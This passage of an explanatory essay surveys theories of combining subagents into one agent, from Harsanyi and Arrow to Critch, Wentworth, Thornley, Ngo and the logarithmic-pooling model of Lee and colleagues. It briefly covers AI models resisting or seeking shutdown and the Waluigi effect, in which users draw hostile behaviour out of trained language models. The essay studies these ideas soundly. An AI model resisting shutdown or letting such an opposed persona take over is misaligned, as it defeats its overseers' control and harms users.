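The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. A subagent's utilities have no natural unit, so multiplying hunger's utilities by ten and dividing its weight by ten leaves the weighted sum unchanged. The utilities also don't measure satisfaction directly, because the proof derives them from the subagent's preferences among gambles. Whoever sets the weights must therefore decide how much one subagent's wishes count against another's, which the subagents themselves disagree about.

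A small difference in the weights can decide who gets everything. For example, two subagents, Alice and Bob, might each want a whole cake and value every extra slice equally. If Alice's weight is 0.51 and Bob's is 0.49, giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.51 and dividing it equally scores 0.50, so Bob gets nothing. With equal weights, every division scores 0.50, so the merged agent has no reason to prefer an equal split. If giving the whole cake to Alice yielded even one extra crumb, the agent would do that instead.

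Tossing a coin for the cake seems fairer, but an agent that maximises expected utility can't prefer the toss to both of its possible results, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of their utilities.

A comment on the same post shows why this matters for bargaining. One agent wants to turn at least 90 per cent of the universe into paperclips, and another wants to turn at least 90 per cent into staples. If they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of winning. A merged agent that simply chose paperclips would leave the staple-maker with no chance, so the staple-maker would rather fight. An even lottery between paperclips and staples would give both a better chance than fighting. But to make this lottery its first choice, the merged agent would have to break the rules of expected utility.

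They could instead toss a coin and build an agent that serves only the winner. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and the resulting agent maximises a utility function. But that function is the winner's, so the goals have not been merged, and the loser has a strong incentive to back out after the toss. The two could also form a coalition, keeping their separate goals and agreeing only on how to make decisions.

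The difficulty is smaller when each extra slice is worth less than the one before. If Alice's and Bob's utilities are the square roots of their shares and their weights are equal, an even split scores 0.71 and giving everything to one of them scores 0.50. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, Alice gets about 69 per cent of the cake. A small change in the weights changes the shares only slightly. Hunger and thirst probably work more like this, since the tenth mouthful does less good than the first, so they would be easier to merge than the goals of the paperclip-maker and the staple-maker.

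### Why voting can't do the job

One might hope to avoid the weights altogether by asking each subagent only for a ranking. The sailors who vote on where to take their boat show one way this can fail, and a mouse that has to choose between eating, drinking and hiding can fail in the same way:

| Subagent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Eat | Drink | Hide |
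| Thirst | Drink | Hide | Eat |
| Fear | Hide | Eat | Drink |

Eating beats drinking by two votes to one, drinking beats hiding, and hiding beats eating. If the mouse votes on two actions at a time and drops the loser, the order of the votes determines what it does. It hides if the first vote is between eating and drinking, but eats if the first vote is between drinking and hiding.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three further conditions. The group must follow any unanimous preference, its ranking of two options must depend only on how the members rank those two, and no member may be a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

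Awarding points for each place in a ranking, for example, avoids cycles but breaks the second condition. Suppose actions get 3, 2, 1 or 0 points for their place in each subagent's ranking. Two subagents rank eating first, then drinking, hiding and grooming. Thirst ranks drinking first, then eating, hiding and grooming. Eating wins by 8 points to 7. If thirst moves eating to the bottom of its list, drinking wins by 7 to 6, even though every subagent still ranks eating and drinking in the same order. A subagent that could learn to misreport its ranking would therefore benefit from doing so.

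Arrow's theorem and Harsanyi's are compatible. Harsanyi considers one fixed set of members and shows what form the group's utility function must take. Arrow asks for a rule that works for any members, using only their rankings. Harsanyi also uses the members' choices between gambles, which show how strongly they prefer one outcome to another.

### Learners with different scales

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas argued in 2006 that learners built from several modules face the same problem. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* introduced a method that adds up the modules' estimates of future reward. This works if one team designs all the rewards together, but it may not work if an engineer adds a module that somebody else wrote with larger rewards.

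*Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) lists the properties that Bhat and colleagues wanted from an arbiter. These include Arrow's conditions and scale invariance, which means that multiplying all of one module's values by the same number must not change the agent's action. With three or more actions, no arbiter can have all of these properties.

The scale of each module's rewards can change what an agent does. Suppose a rabbit sees food just beyond a wolf. Moving towards the food is worth 0.8 to its food module and −0.4 to its safety module, a total of 0.4. Moving away is worth 0.62 and 0.95, a total of 1.57, so the rabbit moves away. If the food module's author had used rewards ten times as large, the module would still rank the two moves the same way, but the totals would be 8 − 0.4 = 7.6 for moving towards the food and 6.2 + 0.95 = 7.15 for moving away.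 The rabbit would then move towards the food, and the wolf would eat it.

If the scales are comparable, this impossibility result no longer applies, because the arbiter doesn't need scale invariance. The size of a module's numbers then carries information that the arbiter ought to use. Return to the mouse's cycle and suppose that the subagents value the actions as follows, on a common scale:

| Subagent | Eat | Drink | Hide |
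|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Thirst | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Fear | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 7 | 5 |

The rankings are the same as before, but the totals put eating first, drinking second and hiding third, without a cycle. Adding up values also meets all of Arrow's conditions except the requirement to use only rankings. But the arbiter needs some reason to think that a 10 from fear means as much as a 10 from hunger.

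Bhat and colleagues proposed giving up the ban on dictators by adding a "benevolent dictator" with its own goal. Simpkins and Isbell built one, an arbiter that is a separate learner and decides which module controls the next move. In a world of 25 squares, the arbiter received a reward of 1 when the rabbit found food, 0 when it met the wolf and 0.5 for every other step. The modules kept their own rewards, which the arbiter never added together.

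When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the safety module's rewards by ten, an agent that summed its modules' values settled on a lower score, but the agent with the arbiter did as well as before. This is expected, because multiplying a module's rewards doesn't change the move it recommends. The two designs scored about the same with the original rewards, so the arbiter's advantage was robustness to reward scale, not better performance in general.

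The arbiter has drawbacks too. To judge every situation, it may have to track the positions of the rabbit, the food and the wolf together, which gives 25³ = 15,625 combinations, whereas each module handles only 625. Someone also still has to decide how much danger a given amount of food is worth. The arbiter has a single utility function, but its designer wrote that function separately instead of deriving it from the modules' goals, so it solves the practical problem without merging those goals.

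### When the members disagree about the facts

Even a well-chosen set of weights can be wrong if the members have different beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied two parties who build a machine to act for both, such as two countries sharing an AI system or a couple sharing a robot. He looked for efficient policies, meaning no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other.

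In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. The cake will look either red or green to the robot. Alice is 90 per cent sure it will look red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green.

Alice and Bob could tell the robot to split the cake, which gives each of them 20. Or they could bet, with Alice getting the whole cake if it looks red and Bob getting it if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, so both prefer the bet.

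The robot can carry out this bet only if the weights change after it sees the cake. With fixed weights that add up to 1, it would give Alice the whole cake only if her weight were at least two thirds, and would give Bob the whole cake only if her weight were at most one third. In between, it would split the cake whatever the colour.

Critch proved that an efficient policy must change them in a particular way. It multiplies each member's starting weight by the probability that this member gave to what the machine has observed so far. At each step, the machine then chooses the action that maximises

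*w*<sub>A</sub>*P*<sub>A</sub>(*o*)*E*<sub>A</sub>[*U*<sub>A</sub>] + *w*<sub>B</sub>*P*<sub>B</sub>(*o*)*E*<sub>B</sub>[*U*<sub>B</sub>].

Here *w*<sub>A</sub> is Alice's starting weight, *P*<sub>A</sub>(*o*) is the probability she gave to the observations *o*, given the machine's actions, and *E*<sub>A</sub>[*U*<sub>A</sub>] is her expected utility according to her own beliefs. The other terms are the same quantities for Bob.

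If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20, so the robot gives Alice the whole cake.

Milder disagreements have smaller effects. If Alice were only 60 per cent sure of red and Bob only 60 per cent sure of green, her weight after red would be 0.6. Giving her the whole cake would score 18, so the robot would still split it. But if the robot looked twice before deciding, with the same odds each time, and saw red both times, her weight would be 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. Giving her the whole cake would then score 20.8, slightly more than splitting it.

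The proof treats the machine as a single agent that is uncertain which of two imaginary worlds it is in. Alice's beliefs are correct and her utility counts in one world, and the same is true of Bob's in the other. The starting weights are the probabilities of these worlds, and the machine updates them like any other beliefs. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, every observation multiplies both weights by the same amount, so their ratio never changes and the result is Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

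Critch suggests that a person whose mind worked this way might experience the shift towards one set of values as discovering the answer to a moral question. But the proof gives no evidence that anyone's mind works this way. Hunger and thirst circuits in one brain may also draw on the same senses and memories, in which case their predictions would differ too little to shift much influence between them.

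An outsider who thought red and green equally likely would expect the bet to give Alice and Bob only 15 each, less than the 20 each would get from splitting the cake. Alice and Bob both prefer the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong. A member that gave no chance to something that then happened would permanently lose all influence, however much it cared about what came next.

An efficient machine can also be unfair. One that serves only Alice is efficient, because no change could help Bob without making Alice worse off. The two still have to bargain over their starting weights, and Critch notes that they might exaggerate how well they could do alone or misreport their beliefs. His proof also assumes that each knows the other's beliefs and has learned all they want to from them.

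### Committees with vetoes

Harsanyi and Critch both have the merged agent maximise some expected utility, so it can compare every pair of options. In a 2019 post, *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth questioned whether a sensible agent has to be able to do this. He considered agents with incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good.

Suppose a committee of two shares a pizza and changes it only if both members agree. One wants mushrooms and the other wants pepperoni, so the committee refuses to swap either pizza for the other. It doesn't regard the two pizzas as equally good. If it did, one extra olive on the other pizza would be enough to make it swap, but the member who would lose their favourite topping still objects.

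People often defend utility functions by pointing out that an agent without one can be exploited. The three sailors, for instance, would pay a little for each move to a place most of them preferred, and could end up back where they started with less money.

Nobody can exploit the committee with vetoes this way, even though it has no utility function. It accepts a trade only if no member objects, so no series of trades can leave any member worse off than at the start. This protection comes mainly from the unanimity rule, because the sailors also have consistent individual rankings and their majority votes still form a cycle.

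Wentworth also argued that any agent that has incomplete preferences but can't be exploited behaves like a committee of this kind. He compared such agents to financial markets, where traders make only the exchanges they agree to and the outcome depends on how earlier trades distributed the wealth. This is a useful description of behaviour, but it isn't evidence that the agent contains separate parts, because one undivided agent could have the same gaps in its preferences.

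### Completing the preferences by contract

Wentworth later changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, credit the idea to a colleague named Nate, who had pointed out that the members could do better by making a contract. In their example, John and David share a pizza and value the toppings differently:

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
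|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David get three offers to replace their current pizza with a randomly chosen one, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John blocks any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any move from anchovy to pepperoni.

No utility function fits these preferences. If "no preference" meant "equally good", mushroom would be as good as anchovy, and anchovy as good as pepperoni. Mushroom would then be as good as pepperoni, which both men deny.

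Under the contract, John no longer vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David no longer vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. Together they now have a complete ranking, from best to worst, of sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

If they begin with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings, the chances of ending with each pizza are:

| Arrangement | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
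|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 0.8% | 10.4% | 23.2% | 16.8% | 48.8% |
| Both give up these vetoes | 0.8% | 5.6% | 29.6% | 15.2% | 48.8% |
| John gives his up, David does so with probability 7/9 | 0.8% | 5.6% | 28.0% | 16.8% | 48.8% |

When both men keep their vetoes, each has an expected utility of 3.024. If both give them up, David's rises to 3.056 and John's to 3.104. David gains less because they end up with anchovy, his second favourite, less often. If offers of pepperoni were much more common than offers of anchovy, giving up the vetoes could lower David's expected utility.

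Wentworth and Lorell deal with this by adding chance to the contract. When the men sign it, a random draw decides whether David has to give up his veto. At a probability of 7/9, they get anchovy exactly as often as they did without the contract. The contract only moves 4.8 per cent of outcomes from mushroom to pepperoni, which both men prefer, so each man's expected utility rises to 3.072.

The same kind of contract works whenever an agent prefers one option to another but ranks neither against a third. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a committee's members will keep making these contracts until no such gaps in its preferences remain, and that the committee then has a utility function. They conclude that an agent that never follows a plan when a better one is available must be maximising utility.

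They admit several weaknesses. The members look far enough ahead to sign a contract but think only about the next pizza when they trade. This inconsistency makes sense if a designer or natural selection sets the preferences in advance, but less sense if the members do so themselves. John and David must also agree about which offers are likely, though a bet like Alice and Bob's might work if they don't. Bargaining over the contract might also break down.

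*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* shows why the two sides can seem to be arguing about different things. One speaker says that competition weeds out systems from which others can extract resources, but sees no equally strong pressure against preferences that depend on past trades. The other replies that a system with such preferences passes up free gains. Both are right about the veto committee, which never takes a sure loss but misses improvements that both members would welcome.

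### Does an agent with gaps have to lose out?

The argument matters for AI because the philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build agents that neither resist nor seek shutdown. If an agent considers early and late shutdown equally good, the slightest advantage to either gives it a reason to interfere. An agent that doesn't rank them at all should be less easily swayed. If such agents tended to complete their own preferences, they could lose this protection.

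Thornley answered that the committee misses gains because of its veto rule, not because of the gaps in its preferences. Under that rule, it considers only the next trade and keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. An agent with the same preferences can follow a different rule.

Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza and know they can swap it for anchovy, then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. Under the veto rule, they refuse the first swap and keep the mushroom. An agent that compares whole plans sees that it can end up with any of the three. It rejects keeping the mushroom because pepperoni is better, so it accepts the anchovy and can then keep it or swap it for pepperoni. It avoids ending up with mushroom without having to rank anchovy against pepperoni.

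An agent willing to swap unranked options can end up worse off. It might trade pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom, even though it prefers pepperoni to mushroom. It can avoid this by remembering what it has given up and refusing any option that is worse. Its choices then depend on its history, but nobody can exploit it.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (August 2023) formally proved that an agent following a rule of this general kind never does worse than it could have done, given its knowledge and preferences, even though those preferences remain incomplete. This refutes the claim that avoiding such plans requires a utility function. The proof sets no limit on the number of choices, so Wentworth's objection that counterexamples with only a few choices leave out most of the trades a real agent could make does not apply to it.

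A subtler worry is that an agent with incomplete preferences will come to behave as if they were complete. Each option it turns down restricts what it may accept later, and enough restrictions could amount to a full ranking. The 2023 proof shows that this effect is limited when the agent fails to foresee some of its choices.

Critch's mathematics shows that if the members share beliefs and the agent can randomise, any efficient plan for a fixed set of choices maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities. This suggests why foresight matters. A committee that planned ahead for the three pizza offers would reject the veto rule, because the contract is better for both men. It would follow some plan that a utility maximiser could also have chosen. In that one situation, completing the preferences by contract and planning ahead without completing them could produce the same behaviour.

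The difference appears when the committee faces a choice it did not foresee. It might choose pepperoni over anchovy one day and the reverse the next. Pepperoni has the higher weighted sum if David's weight is below two thirds, and anchovy does if it is above. At exactly two thirds the sums are equal, but an extra olive on one pizza would then make its sum higher. If the committee sometimes chose each pizza even when the other had the olive, no single set of weights would fit its behaviour. If it had foreseen both days, it would have had to plan for them together, and one set of weights would have fit both choices.

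Wentworth and Lorell are therefore right about short-sighted committees that can make binding contracts, but wrong that every agent that avoids needless losses must have a utility function. It is still unclear whether real agents would keep gaps in their preferences. Training or natural selection might favour a complete ranking because it is simpler to store and follow than a rule that requires remembering every option the agent has given up. Either process might equally leave the gaps in place if they rarely lead to a loss.

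## Can a coalition of subagents be an agent without merging their goals?

John and David formed a simple coalition. They kept separate goals but shared a rule for changing their pizza. In 2025, Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher, argued that coalitions are a better model of intelligent agents than a single utility function. He calls this idea coalitional agency, and thinks it may apply to people, companies and countries as well as AI.

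### Why members might refuse to merge

A merged agent that maximises Harsanyi's weighted sum can leave one member with none of the cake. Ngo's deeper objection is that nothing in the merged agent protects either member after the merger. The members fix the weights when they merge, and a member who loses out in a situation nobody foresaw can't reopen the bargain.

The subagents also have reason to exaggerate, as brain systems that share a limited supply may do. If asking two subagents, Work and Rest, is the only way to learn their utilities, each can get its way more often by overstating its own. A designer who could see their true utilities would avoid this problem, but the subagents can't avoid it by themselves.

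Ngo therefore thinks they should agree on an incentive-compatible procedure, meaning one that each member does best by following. His example is "I cut, you choose", in which one person divides a cake and the other picks a piece. Each can guarantee themselves at least half the cake's value by their own reckoning. But the cutter can sometimes do better than cutting two pieces they value equally. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, the cutter likes both equally, and the chooser cares only about chocolate. A cutter who knows this can put 51 per cent of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. The chooser will take the first piece, leaving the cutter with nearly three quarters of the cake.

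Subagents could also divide decisions among themselves by type, vote, or let one member choose who decides. Ngo thinks they should bargain over procedures like these because bargaining over outcomes would require them to list every situation they might face.

### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo also approaches coalitions through active inference, a neuroscience theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense. A goal, in this theory, is a prediction so firm that it is easier to change the world than to give up the prediction. Ngo likes that the theory unites beliefs and goals, but thinks it leaves out the rivalry between goals. He proposes three different mechanisms, one each for disagreements between subagents about beliefs, actions and values.

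For beliefs, he proposes a prediction market. Suppose two subagents forecast rain and the whole agent averages their forecasts. One thinks the chance is 70 per cent and expects the other to say 50. It can raise the average from 60 to 70, the figure it believes, by saying 90. In a market, they would trade a contract that pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. At a price of 0.50, the first subagent expects to gain 0.20 on each contract, so it has a reason to buy until the price reaches 0.70. Subagents that are often right grow richer and gain influence, much as Critch's machine gives more weight to members whose predictions come true.

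But a subagent may also care about what the whole agent does with the forecast. Rest could overpay for rain contracts to keep the person indoors. It would lose money on average, so it couldn't do this forever, but it might when the decision mattered most.

Ngo prefers an auction for choosing actions. A trader can profit by predicting one part of a plan, but carrying out a plan requires control over all of it. For example, selling the house to move abroad is a mistake if another subagent then refuses to go. In the auction, the winner pays its bid, carries out its whole plan and receives the resulting reward, so it has no reason to bid more than the reward it expects.

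Values need something else, because no later event will settle whether rest matters more than work. Ngo suggests random ballot voting, which Newberry and Ord had proposed for moral decisions. Each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the vote. Suppose Work and Rest have half the votes each and must choose a plan for the weekend:

| Plan | Value to Work | Value to Rest |
|---|---|---|
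| Work both days | 10 | 0 |
| Rest both days | 0 | 10 |
| One day of each | 7 | 7 |
| Work both days but finish early | 9 | 2 |
| Work both days and both nights | 8 | −10 |

If each votes for its favourite, each has an expected value of 5. If both instead vote for one day of each, both get 7. Ngo expects repeated deals like this to build large coalitions out of small ones. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out this method, because the outcome depends partly on chance.

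Bargaining also invites threats. Suppose Work announces that it will vote for working both days and both nights. Its own expected value falls from 5 to 4, but Rest's falls from 5 to 0. Rest might now accept a plan it would have refused before, such as working both days but finishing early, which is worth 2 to it. Ngo acknowledges this weakness. The members could agree in advance to exclude such threats, but they would then have to bargain over which plans to exclude.

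A threat works only if a subagent can predict its rival's response, which a hunger circuit presumably can't do. In his earlier post *Coalitional agency*, Ngo assumes that goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and try to preserve themselves. He considers this plausible for subagents that resemble whole worldviews, but less so for simpler ones. The subagents that could use his procedures most fully are therefore also the most likely to threaten each other.

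Ngo conjectures that expected-utility maximisers who bargained over how to make decisions would often settle on something like this combination of markets, auctions and votes. The coalition would have beliefs, given by the market prices, and goals, given by the votes. Ngo cites Critch's result in support, but that result concerns only how influence should follow successful predictions and gives no reason to expect auctions or random ballots. He describes the work as vague and tentative.

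### A theory for every level

A company consists of departments, which consist of people, and the company can itself join a trade association. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit asks for a mathematical theory that treats the wholes and the parts at every level as the same kind of object.

A theory in which agents vote to produce a contract doesn't meet this demand, because the contract has no beliefs or goals and so can't vote at the next level up. The theory could describe how a company's departments reach an agreement, but not how the company bargains with other companies. Ngo's conjecture would help by giving the coalition its own beliefs and goals, but he hasn't shown that the coalition could then act as a member of a larger one.

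Kulveit also wants the theory to describe conflicts between a whole and its parts. A company may hold beliefs that its employees don't share, try to make them more loyal, or gain power at their expense. One person may suppress many of their desires in an "internal dictatorship", while another tries to earn the trust of theirs. Kulveit hopes a theory could eventually define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. He compares the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers understood parts of it but had no common mathematics.

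Kulveit uses Dennett's test, which counts a group as an agent if treating it as one helps to predict its behaviour. A reader's review of the post suggests a stricter test, in which a decision shows intent if some set of beliefs and some utility function would make it the single best choice. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both choose to toss. Tossing could be the best choice for each player if they believe that the other will anticipate and beat any fixed choice. But it can't be the single best choice for the pair, because together they control the whole result, and for an expected-utility maximiser at least one possible result of a toss is always as good as the toss itself.

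By this test, each player is an agent but the pair is not. A coalition that chose its weekend plans by random ballot would fail in the same way, but it would pass if its members had agreed to spend one day on each option.

### Agents as probability distributions

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) meet Kulveit's main demand by representing every agent, at every level, as a probability distribution over the same outcomes. Following active inference, they assume that an agent gives high probability to what it wants and acts accordingly. For example, an agent that likes cats gives high probability to seeing itself stroke one.

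There are two standard ways to combine such distributions. If member *i* gives outcome *o* the probability *P<sub>i</sub>*(*o*) and has weight β<sub>*i*</sub>, with the weights adding up to 1, linear pooling takes the ordinary weighted average:

*P*(*o*) = Σβ<sub>*i*</sub>*P<sub>i</sub>*(*o*).

Logarithmic pooling takes a weighted geometric average:

*P*(*o*) = (1/*Z*) Π*P<sub>i</sub>*(*o*)<sup>β<sub>*i*</sub></sup>,

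where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Linear pooling is equivalent to picking a member at random and letting it decide. Logarithmic pooling gives each member something close to a veto, because one very small probability pulls the product down. If two equally weighted members assign an outcome probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, linear pooling gives about 0.05, while logarithmic pooling gives their geometric average, 0.01, before rescaling.

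Lee and colleagues define a member's utility for an outcome as log *P<sub>i</sub>*(*o*). The utility of a logarithmic pool is then the weighted sum of its members' utilities, up to a constant. The pool therefore merges their goals, though it chooses outcomes at random in proportion to their probabilities instead of always picking the best one. For coalitions, the theory provides a way to check whether each member gains by joining.

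The check is the welfare gap, the member's expected utility when the pool acts minus its expected utility when it acts alone:

Δ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ*P*(*o*) log *P<sub>i</sub>*(*o*) − Σ*P<sub>i</sub>*(*o*) log *P<sub>i</sub>*(*o*).

This equals *H*(*P<sub>i</sub>*) − *H*(*P*) − KL(*P*‖*P<sub>i</sub>*), where the entropy *H* measures how spread out a distribution is and KL measures how far the pool's distribution departs from the member's. A member therefore gains only if the pool's entropy is lower than its own by more than the KL term.

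### When every member can gain

With only two outcomes, such as working and resting, the members can't all gain. If a member gives working a probability of *x<sub>i</sub>* and the pool gives it *x*, the welfare gap is

(*x* − *x<sub>i</sub>*) log[*x<sub>i</sub>*/(1 − *x<sub>i</sub>*)].

A member that leans towards working gains only if the pool leans further towards working, and the same is true of resting. But the pool's probabilities always lie between those of its members, so it can't lean further either way than every member. For example, if two equally weighted members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to working, the logarithmic pool assigns it 0.79. The first member loses 0.25 and the second gains 0.08. If one member leans towards working and the other towards resting, both lose.

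Linear pooling fails for any number of outcomes. Averaging different distributions produces one that is more uncertain than the members' distributions are on average, which lowers the members' average welfare. The pool also differs from the members' distributions, which lowers it further. The weighted average of the welfare gaps is therefore negative, so at least one member must lose.

With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit everyone. Suppose Work and Rest both strongly favour having dinner, but each has a weaker wish that the other strongly opposes:

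| | Have dinner | Keep working | Go to bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| Rest | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Linear pool | 0.899 | 0.0505 | 0.0505 |

The weights are equal, so the geometric average is 0.899 for dinner and √(0.1 × 0.001) = 0.01 for each of the other outcomes. These add up to 0.919, and dividing by this total gives the logarithmic pool. On its own, Work has an expected utility of

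0.899 ln 0.899 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.001 ln 0.001 ≈ −0.33.

This rises to about −0.20 under the logarithmic pool, a gain of 0.13, and falls to −0.56 under the linear pool, a loss of 0.23. By symmetry, the same is true of Rest. The logarithmic pool does better because each member nearly vetoes the other's private wish, which leaves the dinner they both prefer.

Some groups of members can't form such a pool, whatever the weights. Suppose Work, Rest and Play each give 98 per cent to a different outcome and 1 per cent to each of the other two. A member gains only if the pool gives its favourite more than 98 per cent, and the pool can't do that for all three.

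A coalition can also benefit a member while harming one of that member's own parts. For example, Work might itself be an equal pool of two parts. One, an obsession, assigns a probability of 91 per cent to working, 8 per cent to dinner and 1 per cent to bed. The other assigns almost all its probability to dinner, and together they produce Work's original probabilities. Splitting Work this way leaves the pool with Rest unchanged, so Work still gains 0.13, but the obsession loses about 2.2. The theory can therefore describe one of the conflicts between levels that interest Kulveit, and it shows that a coalition that benefits all its members may still contain a part with a strong reason to disrupt it.

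### What log-probability leaves out

These results depend on measuring welfare by log-probability. Lee and colleagues justify this by pointing out that developers train most modern neural networks, including language models, to maximise the log-probability of the training data. Many networks also add up scores for each outcome before turning them into probabilities, and splitting that sum into parts is equivalent to logarithmic pooling.

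This is a good reason to use logarithmic pooling, but a weaker reason to treat log-probability as welfare. Training rewards a network for giving high probability to existing text, whereas the welfare gap measures how much a member likes the outcomes the pool produces. Using log-probability as welfare also equates expecting an outcome with wanting it, but a pessimist may expect rain without wanting it.

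Lee and colleagues also prove that if welfare can differ from log-probability, every member can gain even with two outcomes. Suppose one member works 90 per cent of the time but would rather rest, and another rests 90 per cent of the time but would rather work. An equal pool gives each outcome a probability of one half, so each member's chance of getting what it wants rises from 10 to 50 per cent. The impossibility result for two outcomes so depends on how welfare is measured and doesn't apply to coalitions in general.

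The measure also exaggerates the benefit of cooperation in the dinner example. If the evening always ended in dinner, Work's utility would be ln 0.899, or about −0.11, which is better than the −0.20 it gets from the pool. Work could therefore have gained more by being more decisive on its own than by joining the pool.

### Luigi and Waluigi

After developers train a language model to be helpful or polite, users sometimes find it easier to draw out the opposite behaviour. This is called the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's mischievous rival in the Mario video games. Lee and colleagues represent the effect by treating the language model's personas as members of a logarithmic pool. Training gives the benevolent persona, Luigi, more weight, while a limit on how much the model may change keeps its overall behaviour close to what it was.

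Suppose a model can reply only kindly or rudely. The log-odds of a kind reply (the natural logarithm of the ratio of kind to rude probability) are then the weighted average of the personas' log-odds. Suppose these are 2 for Luigi, 0 for a neutral persona and −2 for Waluigi, with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The average is 0.8, so about 69 per cent of replies are kind. If Luigi's weight rises to 0.6 and the share of kind replies is to stay the same, Waluigi's weight must double to 0.2, because 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.8. This leaves a weight of 0.2 for the neutral persona.

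The general result uses each persona's log-probabilities minus their average under the pool, written *v*. For small changes in the weights, the change in the pool's log-probabilities is approximately ΣΔβ<sub>*i*</sub>*v<sub>i</sub>*. If Luigi's weight rises by δ and the size of this change can't exceed ε, Waluigi's weight must rise by at least about

(δ‖*v*<sub>L</sub>‖² − ε‖*v*<sub>L</sub>‖) / |⟨*v*<sub>W</sub>, *v*<sub>L</sub>⟩|.

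Here ‖*v*<sub>L</sub>‖ measures the strength of Luigi's preferences, and the denominator measures how strongly Waluigi's oppose them.

Lee and colleagues state this bound for a case in which Waluigi is the only opposed persona and no other persona loses weight. That case can't arise because the weights always add up to 1. If Luigi and Waluigi both gain weight, another persona must lose some. The bound holds when the extra weight comes from neutral personas, as in the example. But if the model had a second persona as kind as Luigi, that persona's weight could fall by 0.1 while Waluigi's stayed the same.

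The result depends just as much on the limit on change. If the share of kind replies could rise from 69 to 73 per cent, all of Luigi's extra weight could come from the neutral persona, and Waluigi's weight would stay at 0.1. Developers who train a model to be kind usually want its behaviour to change. So the theorem explains how a tight limit on change could strengthen an opposed persona, but it doesn't show that training a model to be kind must do so.

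Lee and colleagues also prove that bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it can reduce bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone, under the same limit on overall change. For small changes, the effect on the probability of bad outcomes depends on how closely the change in log-probabilities tracks which outcomes are bad, so suppressing a persona that favours those outcomes can use a limited change efficiently. The proof assumes that trainers can bring out such a persona and then suppress it. Lee and colleagues present the analysis as a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have found Waluigi in any real model.

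### Would a coalition last?

Critics of coalitional agency expect coalitions to collapse into rule by one member. Work and Rest could toss a coin for control, and the winner would then be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Ngo replies that this is wasteful. In the weekend example, the coin toss gives each member an expected value of 5, while the compromise gives each 7.

But a merged agent that weighted the members' values equally would also choose the compromise, because the compromise has the highest total value in the table, 14. So if the members can see one another's values and foresee the choices they will face, a coalition offers them little that merging doesn't. A coalition has an advantage when members could lie about their values or when they face choices they didn't plan for.

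A coalition can also become so close that its members stop acting as separate agents. The Portuguese man o' war, which looks like a jellyfish, is a colony of small organisms. Some form the float, while others sting prey, digest food or reproduce, and none can survive alone. Critics argue that strong selection would similarly turn the subagents of a capable agent into parts serving one purpose. Ngo answers that dictatorships may be stable internally but tend to lose to their rivals, as countries that become dictatorships have tended to do. The history of countries is weak evidence about minds, and one reader objects that democracies have been dominant only since the eighteenth century.

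Even members that would all gain from a coalition need a reason to keep its agreements, because there may be no outside authority to enforce them. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo notes that an agent may face great pressure to break a promise made by an earlier, less intelligent version of itself, especially if the promise was a mistake. He suggests that the agent might keep it anyway, because if it breaks its past self's promises, its future self may break the promises it makes now. Keeping old promises may also become easier as the agent gains resources. But the argument about future selves should have little influence on a subagent that expects to remain in control. Ngo leaves open whether agents would converge on keeping their promises.

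Giving every subagent a say in every decision also has a drawback. Ngo accepts that coalitions encourage what the economist Robin Hanson calls "rot", in which organisations become dysfunctional as the boundaries between their parts break down. Giving each subagent a clear area of responsibility or occasionally reorganising the coalition might help, though subagents would have little reason to trust a reorganisation imposed from above.

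### Does the theory predict anything?

A simple chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a fixed rule is a useful agent with no obvious subagents, so an agent doesn't have to be a coalition. If every agent had to consist of smaller agents, each of those would also have to consist of smaller agents, without end.

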